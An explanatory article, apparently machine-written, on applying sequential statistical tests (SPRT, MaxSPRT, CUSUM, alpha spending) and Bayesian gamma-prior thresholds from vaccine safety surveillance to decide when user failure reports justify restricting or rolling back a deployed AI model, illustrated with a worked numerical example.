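# Bayesian and sequential rules for deciding when failure reports justify restricting or rolling back an AI model

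## When do failure reports justify withdrawing a model?

Companies often replace their public AI models, and a new version can behave harmfully in ways that testing before release did not reveal. Evidence arrives gradually after release, through user complaints, journalists' queries and conversations flagged by filters. Someone then has to decide how many reports justify restricting the new model or restoring the old one. Agencies that monitor vaccines and drugs face the same question and answer it with sequential analysis, the branch of statistics for analyzing data as they accumulate.

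Here, a *failure* is one occurrence of the harmful behaviour, whether or not anyone notices it. A *report* is an actual or supposed failure that reaches the people monitoring the model. The *detection probability* is the chance that a failure produces a report. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which failures could occur, such as sessions served or, for a vaccine, doses given.

### The choices at each look

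Each time the operator examines the reports so far (a "look" in statistics), it can continue, investigate, restrict the model or roll it back. *Restriction* means limiting a model's users, features or uses while it stays in service. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list the options in *Deployment Corrections*: block certain users, cap how often people can call the model, filter its outputs, forbid high-stakes applications or, in the extreme case, shut it down. In one of their invented scenarios, a company reinstates a cap on prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers. *Rollback* means replacing a released model with an earlier version.

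In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) study prediction models whose data shift over time. The operator aims to maximize the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each retraining, alert and rollback. Continuing carries no direct penalty. By default, the penalty for a rollback is 20% of the penalty for a retraining, because a rollback takes deployment work but no computing for training. The penalty for an alert is 5%, because an alert takes up a reviewer's time. They deliberately keep the alert penalty above zero, because otherwise nothing in the objective would discourage constant alerts.

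One failure report is seldom enough to decide whether to withdraw a model. The old model sometimes failed too, so a failure under the new one is weak evidence of a change. Suppose the old model averaged one report a day. A report would arrive in the new model's first hour about 4% of the time if the failure rate were unchanged and about 8% if it had doubled, so an early report is only twice as likely under the worse model. But if the old model almost never produced a particular kind of failure, even one genuine case is hard to attribute to chance.

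A signal based on only a few reports can also weaken sharply when one report is corrected. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give a vaccine example with four adverse events. If the vaccine was harmless, each event had a one-in-three chance of falling in the weeks just after the injection. All four fell in those weeks, which would happen by chance 1.2% of the time. A later check moved one event outside those weeks, and the chance of at least three of the four falling there is 11%. For products already on the market, Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, think a single event should not trigger the alarm, and they suggest requiring a minimum of three to six.

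Waiting for certainty allows more failures, and the harm grows with the model's use. If the rate has doubled from one report a day to two, and only one failure in ten produces a report, each day of delay adds ten failures that the old model would not have caused. Kulldorff and Silva contrast surveillance with clinical trials. In a trial, recruiting more patients is expensive, and a slightly late finding affects only the few people enrolled. In surveillance, a longer study is cheap, but the whole population is already using the product, so Kulldorff and Silva rank time to alarm second only to the ability to detect the harm at all.

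### Why the methods come from medicine

A clinical trial enrols too few people to show a rare harm. If a vaccine injures one recipient in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 recipients will have no cases nine times in ten, and a national programme may then give the vaccine to millions. Kulldorff and Silva point out that trials can also exclude the people most at risk, such as the frail. To detect harms that trials miss, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, runs tests on weekly feeds of electronic health records.

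Testing an AI model before release has the same weakness. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions will usually not appear in 100,000 test sessions, and real users do things the testers never thought of. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes this last point about AI agents, and advises operators to give users a way to report failures and to match each report with the record of what the agent did.

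An operator that hosts its own model can revert it in hours, or in about a day for the full rollback that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, whereas nobody can take back a dose of a drug already given. But an agent may already have sent a payment or changed a record in someone else's system, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that a rollback will not reverse some of these effects. The contrast also doesn't hold for models whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable for them.

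### The count model

The standard model treats the number of reports as a Poisson variable, the usual choice when there are very many occasions for an event and each has a tiny, roughly independent chance of producing one. Its mean is the product of three quantities:

mean number of reports = exposure × failure rate × detection probability

If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly *k* reports is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. With a mean of one report a day, 37% of days have no reports, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. So about one day in twelve will look alarming to somebody who expects one report every day, even though the model has not changed.

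The *expected count* is the number of reports the exposure would produce if the failure rate had not risen. The *rate ratio* is the new model's failure rate divided by the comparison rate, so 1 means no change and 2 means a doubling. If the detection probability is the same for both models, the mean number of reports for the new model equals the rate ratio times the expected count. Vaccine monitors use the same statistical model, adjusting the expected count for the age and sex of the people vaccinated.

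The failure rate and the detection probability affect the mean number of reports only through their product, so counts alone cannot distinguish a model that fails more often from one whose failures people report more often.

In the running example, which is invented, the old model drew 1 confirmed report per million sessions. The new model serves 1 million sessions a day, so the operator would expect 1 report a day at the old model's rate. After 10 days the operator has 19 confirmed reports instead of the expected 10.

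The example treats the old model's rate as known exactly, which is reasonable only if that model has a long record. Silva and Maro recommend a variant of the Poisson method that allows for uncertainty in the baseline when the historical comparison group is less than five times as large as the group under surveillance. Whether 19 reports are too many also depends on how often the operator checked the reports and what the operator had reason to believe before release.

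### Error rates and probabilities

A monitoring rule consists of a statistic, which the operator recalculates at each look, and a threshold. An *alarm* (called a signal in the medical literature) occurs when the statistic crosses the threshold. A rule's *false alarm rate*, or type 1 error rate, is the chance of at least one alarm over the whole monitoring period if the failure rate has not risen. Its *power* is the chance of at least one alarm over that period if the failure rate has risen by a stated amount.

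Power depends on the size of the rise and on how long monitoring lasts. Kulldorff and Silva calculated it for a test widely used to monitor vaccine safety, with a 5% false alarm rate. If monitoring runs until the expected count reaches 20, which would take 20 days in the running example, the test detects a doubled rate 92% of the time but a 50% increase only 45% of the time. If monitoring continues until the expected count reaches 50, the test detects the 50% increase 80% of the time. A model whose failure rate has risen by 50% can therefore stay in service for weeks under this test.

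Lowering the threshold increases a test's power and speeds up detection, but it also causes more false alarms. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of how engineers might keep deployed AI dependable, therefore recommends choosing monitoring tests based on the consequences of false alarms and delayed detection.

To calculate the probability that an alarm is genuine, the operator needs a *prior* as well as the rule's false alarm rate and power. The prior is the probability assigned to a raised failure rate before the reports came in, and Bayes' rule uses the reports to update it to a *posterior probability*. Suppose that 10 in 100 new models have a raised rate, and that a rule has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. It will flag about 8 of the 10 models with a raised rate and 4 or 5 of the other 90. An alarm therefore increases the probability of a raised rate from 10%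 to about 64%, not to the 95% that people tend to infer from a 5% false alarm rate.

### Why repeated looks need special rules

A test at the 5% level, run once, gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Monitoring means running the test again as reports come in, and each run adds another chance of a false alarm. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe found in 1969 that an uncorrected 5% test has a 14.2% chance of at least one false alarm over five equally spaced looks at the data. Over ten looks, the chance is about 19%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson's later two-page note with bringing the problem to doctors who could not follow the mathematics.

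Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, set the inflation beside its remedy, a stricter level at every look:

| Number of looks | False alarm rate if every look uses the 5% level | Level each look must use to hold the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

These figures are for a two-sided test on normally distributed measurements, though Pocock found broadly similar inflation for other kinds of data. At 50 looks, roughly a year of weekly checks, the uncorrected false-alarm rate is 32%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm becomes certain. Successive looks share most of their data, so their results tend to agree, and the rate rises more slowly than it would if each look used only fresh data. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

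Pocock gives the example of a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned analyses. At the last one, the difference was significant at the usual 5% level, which would have been enough for a single analysis, but not at the 1.58% level that five analyses require. He judged the apparent advantage of one combination interesting but inconclusive.

Analysing interim data without a stopping rule was common at the time. Of 40 cancer trials in Pocock's survey, 33 had interim analyses, and 22 of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules had none. It is unclear whether clinical AI does better. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after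 deployment.

Pocock's correction requires operators to decide in advance how many times they will analyze the data, so it suits a committee that meets twice a year better than a team that monitors reports as they arrive. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) and its maximized version (MaxSPRT) allow operators to analyze the data after every report. Bayesian rules instead set the threshold on the posterior probability.

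Some statisticians see no need to correct for repeated looks at the data. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of the same name, argued that the likelihood principle should replace error rates as the basis for interpreting data. Under that principle, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, so earlier looks don't affect it. That may be right about the evidence, but an operator who wants to know how often a rule will interrupt sound models still has to count the looks.

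### An alarm is not a proven cause

An alarm shows that a count has crossed a threshold, which can happen by chance or because press coverage prompted more people to complain, a new group of users arrived, or the company made its report button easier to find. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that early in the Vaccine Safety Datalink's work, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to carry less risk of seizures than its replacement, although studies before licensing had led the team to expect the opposite. The raw data showed strong trends in seizure rates over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

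The right remedy depends on what caused the failures. Sadeghian and colleagues observe that a detector that tracks errors can respond the same way to a corrupted data feed and a real change in the world. Retraining is the right response to a real change, but after corruption it fits the model to bad data.

Medical safety monitors treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* compared observed rates with background rates every month and ran further analyses whenever a result met the statistical threshold. An AI operator would first check that the reports are genuine and not duplicates, and that the exposure figure is right. It can also run the reported prompts through the old and new models and compare the answers, a test with no equivalent for a vaccine already given. The operator can restrict the new model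 during these checks, because it can lift the restriction if the new model turns out to be no worse than the old one.

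## Likelihood-ratio tests for accumulating reports

The operator in the running example has 19 reports, where the old model's rate would have produced about 10. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a count favours one hypothesis over another by dividing the probability of the data under the first by their probability under the second. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), a test based on this ratio that an observer can apply after every new observation.

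### Wald's test for counts

The operator first picks a rate ratio R that would be bad enough to act on, such as 2. Under the Poisson model, with m for the expected count, the mean number of reports is Rm if the rate has risen by that factor and m if it has not. The probabilities of seeing exactly x reports are then:

raised rate: e^(−Rm) (Rm)^x / x!

unchanged rate: e^(−m) m^x / x!

Dividing the first by the second cancels x! and m^x and leaves R^x e^(−m(R−1)). Its natural logarithm is the test statistic:

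log likelihood ratio = x ln R − m(R − 1)

With R = 2, each report raises the statistic by 0.69. Between reports, the statistic falls steadily by 1 per day, because the operator expects one report a day.

Wald's test has two boundaries. The operator raises an alarm when the statistic reaches the upper one, stops and concludes that the rate has not risen when it reaches the lower one, and otherwise keeps watching. If a is the false alarm rate that the operator will accept and b is the acceptable chance of missing a rise of size R, the boundaries are approximately:

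upper: ln((1 − b)/a)

lower: ln(b/(1 − a))

Suppose the operator raises an alarm as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary B. Every sequence of reports that ends in an alarm is then about B times as probable under the raised rate as under the unchanged one, so the total chance of an alarm is also about B times as large. That chance is 1 − b under the raised rate and a under the unchanged rate, so B is about (1 − b)/a. The same argument applied to sequences that end at the lower boundary gives the value of that boundary.

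With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the upper boundary is ln 18, or 2.89, and the lower one is −2.25. After 10 days, 19 reports give 19 × 0.693 − 10 = 3.17, which is above the upper boundary and triggers an alarm. Eighteen reports would give 2.48, and the operator would keep watching. Eleven would give −2.38, which is below the lower boundary, so the operator would stop and accept the new model even though 11 is slightly more than expected.

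The boundaries are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past the upper one instead of landing on it. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, gives bounds on the resulting error. In the running example, each report doubles the likelihood ratio, so the ratio can overshoot by at most a factor of two, and the true false alarm rate lies between about 2.5% and 5%. The miss rate stays very close to 10% because the ratio falls continuously to the lower boundary. For exact error rates, an operator can use the power function for Poisson processes that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz derived in *Sequential Decision Problems for Processes with Continuous time Parameter. Testing Hypotheses* (1953).

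### How good the test is, and under what conditions

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whether the rate is unchanged or has risen. The MIT notes call the result unexpectedly strong, since one might expect a test to save observations in one case by using more in the other.

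The theorem requires that the observations be independent and come from the same distribution, and that each hypothesis specify one exact rate. Peskir and Shiryaev (2000), in *Sequential testing problems for Poisson processes*, proved optimality for the case that matters here, a stream of events with two candidate rates. These results don't cover a true rate that matches neither hypothesis, or reports that prompt other reports, as when a complaint goes viral.

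In the running example, the SPRT takes six or seven days on average, whether or not the rate has doubled. A single test at a fixed date would need about 12 and a half days to achieve the same two error rates. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for Brownian motion, a continuous random path that approximates many such statistics over long runs. The SPRT reduces the average sample by 51% when both error rates are 5%, by 41% when both are 20%, and by 58% when both are 1%. As long as the two error rates are equal, the saving stays between 36% and 75%, but a 74% saving would require an error rate of about 2 in 10^40.

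When the two error rates differ, the saving is smaller under whichever hypothesis takes longer to test on average, and in extreme cases it can be almost nothing. For the 5% and 10% used here, their formulas give an average saving of about 45% if the rate has risen and 53% if it hasn't. A particular run can still last longer than the fixed test.

### The cost of fixing the ratio in advance

Kulldorff and Silva warn that the SPRT is very sensitive to the choice of R, and the running example shows this. With R = 2, the 19 reports give a log-likelihood ratio of 3.17, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.89. The same reports give 2.70 with R = 1.5 and 0.87 with R = 3, so neither of those choices raises an alarm.

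A worse problem arises when the true rate ratio, r, is smaller than the ratio R that the operator chose. In the running example, reports then arrive at r per day, and the statistic changes by r ln R − (R − 1) per day on average. For R = 2 that is 0.69r − 1, which is positive only if r exceeds 1/ln 2, about 1.44. Below that value the statistic falls on average, towards the conclusion that the rate has not changed.

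If failures have really risen by 30%, the statistic falls by about 0.1 a day on average, and Wald's approximation gives only a one-in-four chance that it reaches the upper boundary first. Otherwise, the operator stops the test and accepts a model that is 30% worse. A 50% rise triggers an alarm about half the time. When the test misses a rise, collecting more data would not help because the test has already ended.

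The operator can remove the lower boundary and never formally accept the model. The upper boundary then becomes ln(1/a), which is 3.00 for a 5% false alarm rate, and the 19 reports still cross it. If the rate has not risen, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This guarantee is called *anytime-valid* because it holds no matter how often the operator checks or when monitoring stops. But a 30% rise in the rate still pulls the statistic down, and at most about 41% of such rises would ever produce an alarm.

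A smaller R lowers the break-even point, which is (R − 1)/ln R. At R = 1.5 it is 1.23, so the statistic would drift upwards under a 30% rise. However, large rises would take longer to detect, because each report would add only 0.41.

### The maximized test

The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) removes the need to choose R. At each look, the operator uses whichever R above 1 makes the observed count most probable. Setting the derivative of x ln R − m(R − 1) with respect to R to zero gives x/R = m, so the best-fitting ratio is simply x/m, reports divided by expected reports. Putting it back into the formula gives:

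MaxSPRT statistic = x ln(x/m) − (x − m) when x exceeds m, and 0 otherwise

For 19 reports against 10 expected, the best-fitting ratio is 1.9 and the statistic is 3.20. This is slightly above the SPRT's 3.17 because a ratio of 1.9 fits the data better than a ratio of 2.

The operator can't compare 3.20 with Wald's boundary of 2.89, because that boundary assumes a single alternative fixed in advance. MaxSPRT instead uses whichever alternative best fits the data, which favors the raised-rate hypothesis. If monitoring never ended, any fixed threshold would eventually produce a false alarm, so MaxSPRT sets a maximum length, T, in advance, stated as an expected count. The operator raises an alarm if the statistic reaches a critical value before the expected count reaches T, and otherwise ends the surveillance without one.

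Kulldorff and Silva compute the critical value by trial and correction. An alarm can happen only when a report arrives, since the statistic falls between reports. For a trial threshold, they work out how early each successive report would have to arrive to trigger an alarm. They then use the Poisson model to calculate the probability that at least one report arrives early enough when the rate is unchanged. They raise the threshold if this probability is above 5% and lower it if it is below. Three to seven rounds give the value to eight decimal places, and users can look up the value for any plan already in their tables.

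Suppose the operator plans to monitor for 20 days, so T = 20, with a 5% false alarm rate. The critical value is then 3.63. The 19 reports fall short of it, since an alarm by day 10 would require 20. Longer plans have higher critical values because they give the statistic more time to cross the line by chance. The critical value is 3.47 for T = 10, 3.82 for T = 50 and 4.32 for T = 1,000. The operator has to choose the plan before seeing the reports, because otherwise they could pick whichever plan gave the answer they preferred.

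MaxSPRT isn't much slower than the SPRT at catching a doubled rate. Under the 20-day plan, its alarms come after 7 days on average. The two tests differ more when the rise is small. MaxSPRT detects a 50% rise about as often as the SPRT does under the 20-day plan, but a longer plan increases its power. At T = 100, it detects the 50% rise 98% of the time, after about 30 days on average. However, the operator must keep monitoring a sound model until the plan ends, whereas the SPRT would usually finish in a week.

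MaxSPRT is now the standard choice in vaccine monitoring. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 review, found that 11 of 18 published vaccine studies used it or a variant, and that researchers checked the data weekly in more than half of the 18.

One of those variants, the conditional MaxSPRT, suits operators with a short record of the old model. It treats the old model's reports as a sample too and tests whether the two periods could share one rate. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) gives exact critical values for it. If the old model's rate in the running example came from 100 days and 100 reports, the statistic would be 2.84 instead of 3.20. With 10 days and 10 reports, it would be 1.42, which is weak evidence against the new model.

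### Requiring a minimum number of reports

Under the 20-day plan, MaxSPRT can raise an alarm on a single report if it arrives within about 14 minutes of launch. A report would arrive that early by chance about 1% of the time, so the rule uses a fifth of its 5% false-alarm allowance on alarms that few operators would want to act on.

Monitors had sometimes ignored alarms based on one or two events without changing the threshold, which leaves part of the 5% false alarm allowance unused. Kulldorff and Silva recalculated the threshold instead. If an alarm requires at least four reports, the critical value for T = 20 drops from 3.63 to 3.18, and the 19 reports on day 10, whose test statistic is 3.20, are now just enough to raise an alarm.

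They then calculated power and the average time to an alarm for several minimums. The figures below are for T = 20 and a 5% false alarm rate, with times converted to days in the running example.

| Minimum reports | Power, 50% rise | Power, doubled rate | Days to alarm, doubled rate | Days to alarm, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 92.1% | 6.96 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 49.2% | 93.6% | 6.62 | 0.33 |
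| 6 | 53.1% | 94.8% | 6.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 56.2% | 95.7% | 6.96 | 1.00 |

For a doubled rate, a minimum of three or six reports gives both more power and a faster alarm than no minimum. With a minimum of ten, the alarm is no longer faster. For a tenfold rate, any minimum delays the alarm, but a minimum of three delays it by only about an hour. Kulldorff and Silva suggest four as a single number. The gains are modest, as they acknowledge, but the rule takes no extra effort to adopt.

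Requiring a minimum number of reports is different from delaying the first analysis, and Kulldorff and Silva found no good reason to delay it on purpose. If the first analysis under the same plan waits until day 3, a tenfold rise goes undetected until then instead of triggering an alarm after about seven hours. Even when the rule requires four reports, the operator has to watch from the first session, because all four could come on the first morning.

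In practice the operator can turn any of these tests into a list of counts. For the running example:

| Day | SPRT with R = 2: accept the model at or below | SPRT with R = 2: alarm at | MaxSPRT, no minimum: alarm at | MaxSPRT, minimum of four: alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | never | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| 20 | 25 | 34 | 34 | 33 |

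The alarm columns differ by at most one report. The choice of test matters less for a large, early rise than for a small one, where the SPRT's lower boundary can end monitoring too soon. For example, the SPRT would accept a model with 25 reports on day 20, even though that count is 25% above expectation.

### Group looks and alpha spending

Some operators can't analyse every report as it arrives. A safety team may need a week to confirm reports, or a committee may meet monthly. These operators can analyse reports in batches, which statisticians call *group sequential* analysis. Pocock's stricter level at each look is one version, and *alpha spending* is a more flexible one. It sets how much of the total false alarm rate, alpha, the operator may have used by each look.

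Suppose the operator checks the count only on days 10 and 20, and allows a total false-alarm probability of 2.5% by the first check and 5% by the second. With 10 reports expected by day 10, a count of 17 or more would occur by chance 2.7% of the time, which is above the limit. A count of 18 or more would occur 1.4% of the time, so the first threshold is 18. The unused part of the 2.5% carries over to day 20. A threshold of 28 on that day would bring the total false-alarm probability to 5.8%, but 29 keeps it to 4.1%, so the second threshold is 29.

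With only two looks, these thresholds are lower than those for continuous monitoring (18 instead of 19 or 20 on day 10, and 29 instead of 33 or 34 on day 20). But under this schedule, a model with ten times the old failure rate stays in service for ten days before the first check. That delay is hard to justify for a company whose model is already in public use, unless the reports take that long to confirm.

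*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* credits Slud and Wei with the idea of fixing how much error to spend at each look, and Lan and DeMets with extending it. Lan and DeMets make the spending a function of t, the share of the planned information collected so far. One of their functions approximates Pocock's test:

alpha spent by time t = alpha × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

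One alpha-spending function uses 3.1% of a 5% false-alarm budget by the halfway point. Another, which approximates the test of O'Brien and Fleming, uses only about 0.6% by then and saves most of the budget for the end. A clinical trial may prefer the second, since stopping early on thin data could discredit the result. The first suits a model release better if the operator mainly wants to stop a large rise in failures quickly.

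A spending function also lets the operator change the timing of the looks, because each threshold depends on how much information has come in. But the 5% limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the timing doesn't depend on the results. If an operator calls an extra meeting because the count looks bad, that guarantee no longer holds.

Free software can calculate the critical values for these tests. R Documentation's *Critical values for group and continuous sequential analysis with Poisson data* describes a function that takes the planned length of the analysis, the minimum number of events and the group sizes, and gives an example with five looks at expected counts of 5, 11, 17, 22 and 30. The current release, described in Silva and Kulldorff's *Package {Sequential}* (2026), allows group sizes not specified in advance.

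All of these methods assume that a report, once counted, stays counted. Reports to an AI company often have to be removed later. A reviewer may find that one is a duplicate, or that the answer in a screenshot came from another company's model. Silva and Maro simulated this for Poisson counts with a planned false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 8.5% when one counted report later proved false, 11.9% with two, and 17.0% with three. They propose deciding beforehand how many reports might be removed and setting the thresholds high enough to allow for them. Allowing for one removal brought the rate back to 4.7% when one report was removed, but lengthened the average time to an alarm by about 15% when none were. Real reports that arrive late don't cause this problem, and the operator can add them at the next look.

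The 5% also covers only one kind of failure. An operator that monitors 20 independent kinds, each at 5%, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Picking the worst-looking category from all the complaints and then testing it on the same complaints has a similar effect. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) separates the search from the test in drug safety. A broad search, which could cover 225 million pairs of drugs and reactions in a large database, identifies suspected pairs, and a sequential test then follows them over time.

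### When the rate changes long after launch

The SPRT and MaxSPRT both assume that if a model is worse, it has been worse since the first session. This is often wrong for AI models, because a company may change a model's instructions or filters without changing its name, and a business that builds on the model may not hear about the update.

A long good record makes a later rise in the failure rate harder to detect. Suppose the new model draws exactly 60 reports in its first 60 days, as expected, and its failure rate then doubles to two reports a day. With T = 100 and a minimum of four reports, MaxSPRT has a threshold of 3.64. The statistic doesn't reach it until 27 days after the change, because the 60 ordinary days still count in the model's favour. An operator running the SPRT would probably have accepted the model in the first fortnight and stopped testing.

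The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a long period of good behaviour from delaying an alarm. It updates its statistic as the SPRT does, adding ln R for each report and subtracting R − 1 for each unit of expected count, but it resets the statistic to zero whenever it would go negative. This discards any net evidence in the model's favour, so the statistic never has to rise by more than the threshold to trigger an alarm.

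With R = 2 in the running example, each report adds 0.69 to the statistic and each day subtracts 1, but the statistic never falls below zero. If the operator sets the threshold at 4 and the statistic is at zero when the rate doubles, the alarm comes after 8.4 days on average, whether the doubling happens on day 1 or day 400. A 30% rise takes about six weeks to trigger an alarm. The SPRT would usually have missed a rise that small because it would have stopped at its lower boundary, which the CUSUM doesn't have.

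The CUSUM runs indefinitely, so it will eventually raise a false alarm, and its total false alarm rate can't be held to 5%. Operators therefore set the threshold by the average time to a false alarm. In the example, that average is a little over 200 days at a threshold of 4, so a team monitoring ten kinds of failure this way would get a false alarm about every three weeks.

The CUSUM also has an optimality result under Lorden's criterion, by which the best test has the shortest worst-case average delay among all tests that average at least a given time between false alarms. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* notes that for processes that move in jumps, the only known proof covers a proportional change in the rate of a Poisson-type process, which is the situation here. As with the SPRT, the proof is for a rise of the size the operator assumed.

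If the operator knows when an update took place, it can do better than a CUSUM by starting a new SPRT or MaxSPRT on that date. If it doesn't know, the CUSUM can raise an alarm and also give a rough estimate of when the rate changed, which is the last time the statistic was zero. The operator can then compare that date with the log of recent updates.

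## Bayesian alarm thresholds

A Bayesian rule gives the probability that the new model is worse, whereas the likelihood-ratio tests measure only how strongly the reports favour a raised rate. The operator chooses a prior for the rate ratio, updates it after each batch of reports, and raises an alarm when the probability that the ratio exceeds a chosen value passes a threshold. *Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction* (Bu, Schuemie and colleagues, 2023) lists 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 as common thresholds. An operator can also derive the threshold from the harm that a false alarm or a delay would cause.

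### Updating the rate ratio

For Poisson counts, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which covers all positive ratios. Gamma(c, d) has mean c/d, and its density at a rate ratio R is proportional to R^(c−1) e^(−dR). As before, x is the number of reports and m is the expected count. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data:

prior: R^(c−1) e^(−dR)

probability of x reports: proportional to R^x e^(−mR)

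posterior: proportional to R^(c+x−1) e^(−(d+m)R)

The posterior is also a gamma distribution. The operator updates a Gamma(c, d) prior by adding the number of reports, x, to c and the expected number, m, to d, which gives Gamma(c + x, d + m). The result is the same whether the data arrive in one batch or fifty. The prior acts like an earlier record in which c reports arrived when d were expected.

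In the running example, suppose the operator starts with a Gamma(2, 2) prior, which has a mean of 1 and gives a 41% chance that the new model's rate is higher than the old one's. After 10 days and 19 reports, the posterior is Gamma(21, 12). Its mean is 21/12, or 1.75, a little below the observed ratio of 1.9 because the prior pulls the estimate towards 1.

When c is a whole number, a spreadsheet can compute the probabilities. The chance that the ratio exceeds r equals the chance that a Poisson variable with mean r(d + m) is at most c + x − 1. For r = 1, the Poisson mean is 12 and the chance of 20 or fewer is 0.988. For r = 1.5, the mean is 18 and the chance falls to 0.73.

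The same 19 reports therefore raise an alarm at all three common thresholds if the operator tests for any rise in the rate, but at none of them if the operator tests for a rise of more than half. The drawback of testing for any rise is that, over long monitoring, even a 2% rise will trigger an alarm. Testing for a rise of more than half is slower. If exactly two reports arrive every day, the probability that the ratio exceeds 1 passes 0.95 on day 6, but the probability that it exceeds 1.5 doesn't pass 0.95 until about day 25.

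### How the prior moves the alarm

A more sceptical prior puts more probability near 1. Gamma(10, 10) and Gamma(20, 20) have a mean of 1, like Gamma(2, 2), but count as 10 and 20 days of ordinary reports instead of two. The table gives the number of reports that would raise an alarm under each prior if the operator requires a 95% probability that the ratio exceeds 1.

| Day | Gamma(2, 2) | Gamma(10, 10) | Gamma(20, 20) |
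|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| 10 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| 20 | 29 | 30 | 32 |

The 19 reports received by day 10 are enough to trigger the alarm under the first two priors, but one too few under the third. If two reports arrive every day, the alarm comes on day 6, 8 or 10, depending on the prior. The prior matters most in the first days and has less effect as reports accumulate.

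A sceptical prior thus has much the same effect as requiring a minimum number of reports. *Accelerating clinical development of HIV vaccine strategies* describes a trial design that re-examines safety after every participant and treats the vaccine as unsafe once there is a 95% probability that fewer than 95% of recipients tolerate it. The prior for the share who tolerate the vaccine is a Beta(6, 0.3) distribution, which the designers call enthusiastic. If the first participant has a serious reaction, the probability that fewer than 95% of recipients tolerate the vaccine is about 84%, and the trial continues. A serious reaction in the second participant as well raises this probability to almost 98%, and the trial stops.

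In *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential Analysis in Post-licensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, Li, Stewart and Rose measured the effect of the prior by simulation. They used gamma priors whose most probable value was 1, and raised an alarm when the 95% posterior interval lay wholly above 1, which requires roughly a 98% probability that the rate is raised. Each simulated programme had ten looks. At the middle of the three background rates they tested, about 14 adverse events were expected between looks. At that rate, widening the prior's variance from 0.1 to 5 raised the false alarm rate from 5.5% to 9.6%, but alarms for a 20% rise in risk came sooner, after an average of 4.4 looks instead of 5.1.

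MaxSPRT had a false alarm rate of 0.8% in the same simulation, but it missed the 20% rise 62% of the time, whereas the Bayesian rule missed it 26% to 29% of the time. Much of that gap comes from the thresholds. Li and colleagues used a MaxSPRT threshold meant for continuous testing but tested the data only ten times, which kept its false alarm rate well below the 5% limit. The Bayesian rule's false alarm rate exceeded 5%. A stricter Bayesian rule, with a 97.5% interval, had a false alarm rate of 3% and missed the rise 39% of the time, still less often than MaxSPRT.

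They also reanalysed seizures after flu vaccination in young children in 2010–2011. The Bayesian rule raised an alarm in week 11, after 7 seizures where 2.5 were expected. MaxSPRT raised its alarm two weeks and about 34,000 doses later. The prior used here, with variance 1, has a mean of 1.6 and assigns a probability of about 69% to a raised rate before any data come in, although Li and colleagues describe their prior as favouring no elevated risk. An operator should check how much probability a prior gives to a raised rate, because its most probable value alone can mislead.

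### Why the Bayes factor is only 4.7

Some Bayesian rules instead set the threshold on a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If a hypothesis allows several rates, the probability under it is averaged over the prior. Bu and colleagues give 10, 20 and 30 as common thresholds.

Take the hypothesis that the rate ratio is exactly 1, against the alternative that it follows the Gamma(2, 2) prior. If the ratio is 1, the chance of exactly 19 reports in 10 days is 0.37%. Averaged over the prior, it is 1.74%. The Bayes factor is the second divided by the first, about 4.7, which is well short of 20. In general:

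Bayes factor = d^c × Γ(c + x) × e^m / (Γ(c) × (d + m)^(c+x))

where Γ(n) is (n − 1)! for whole numbers.

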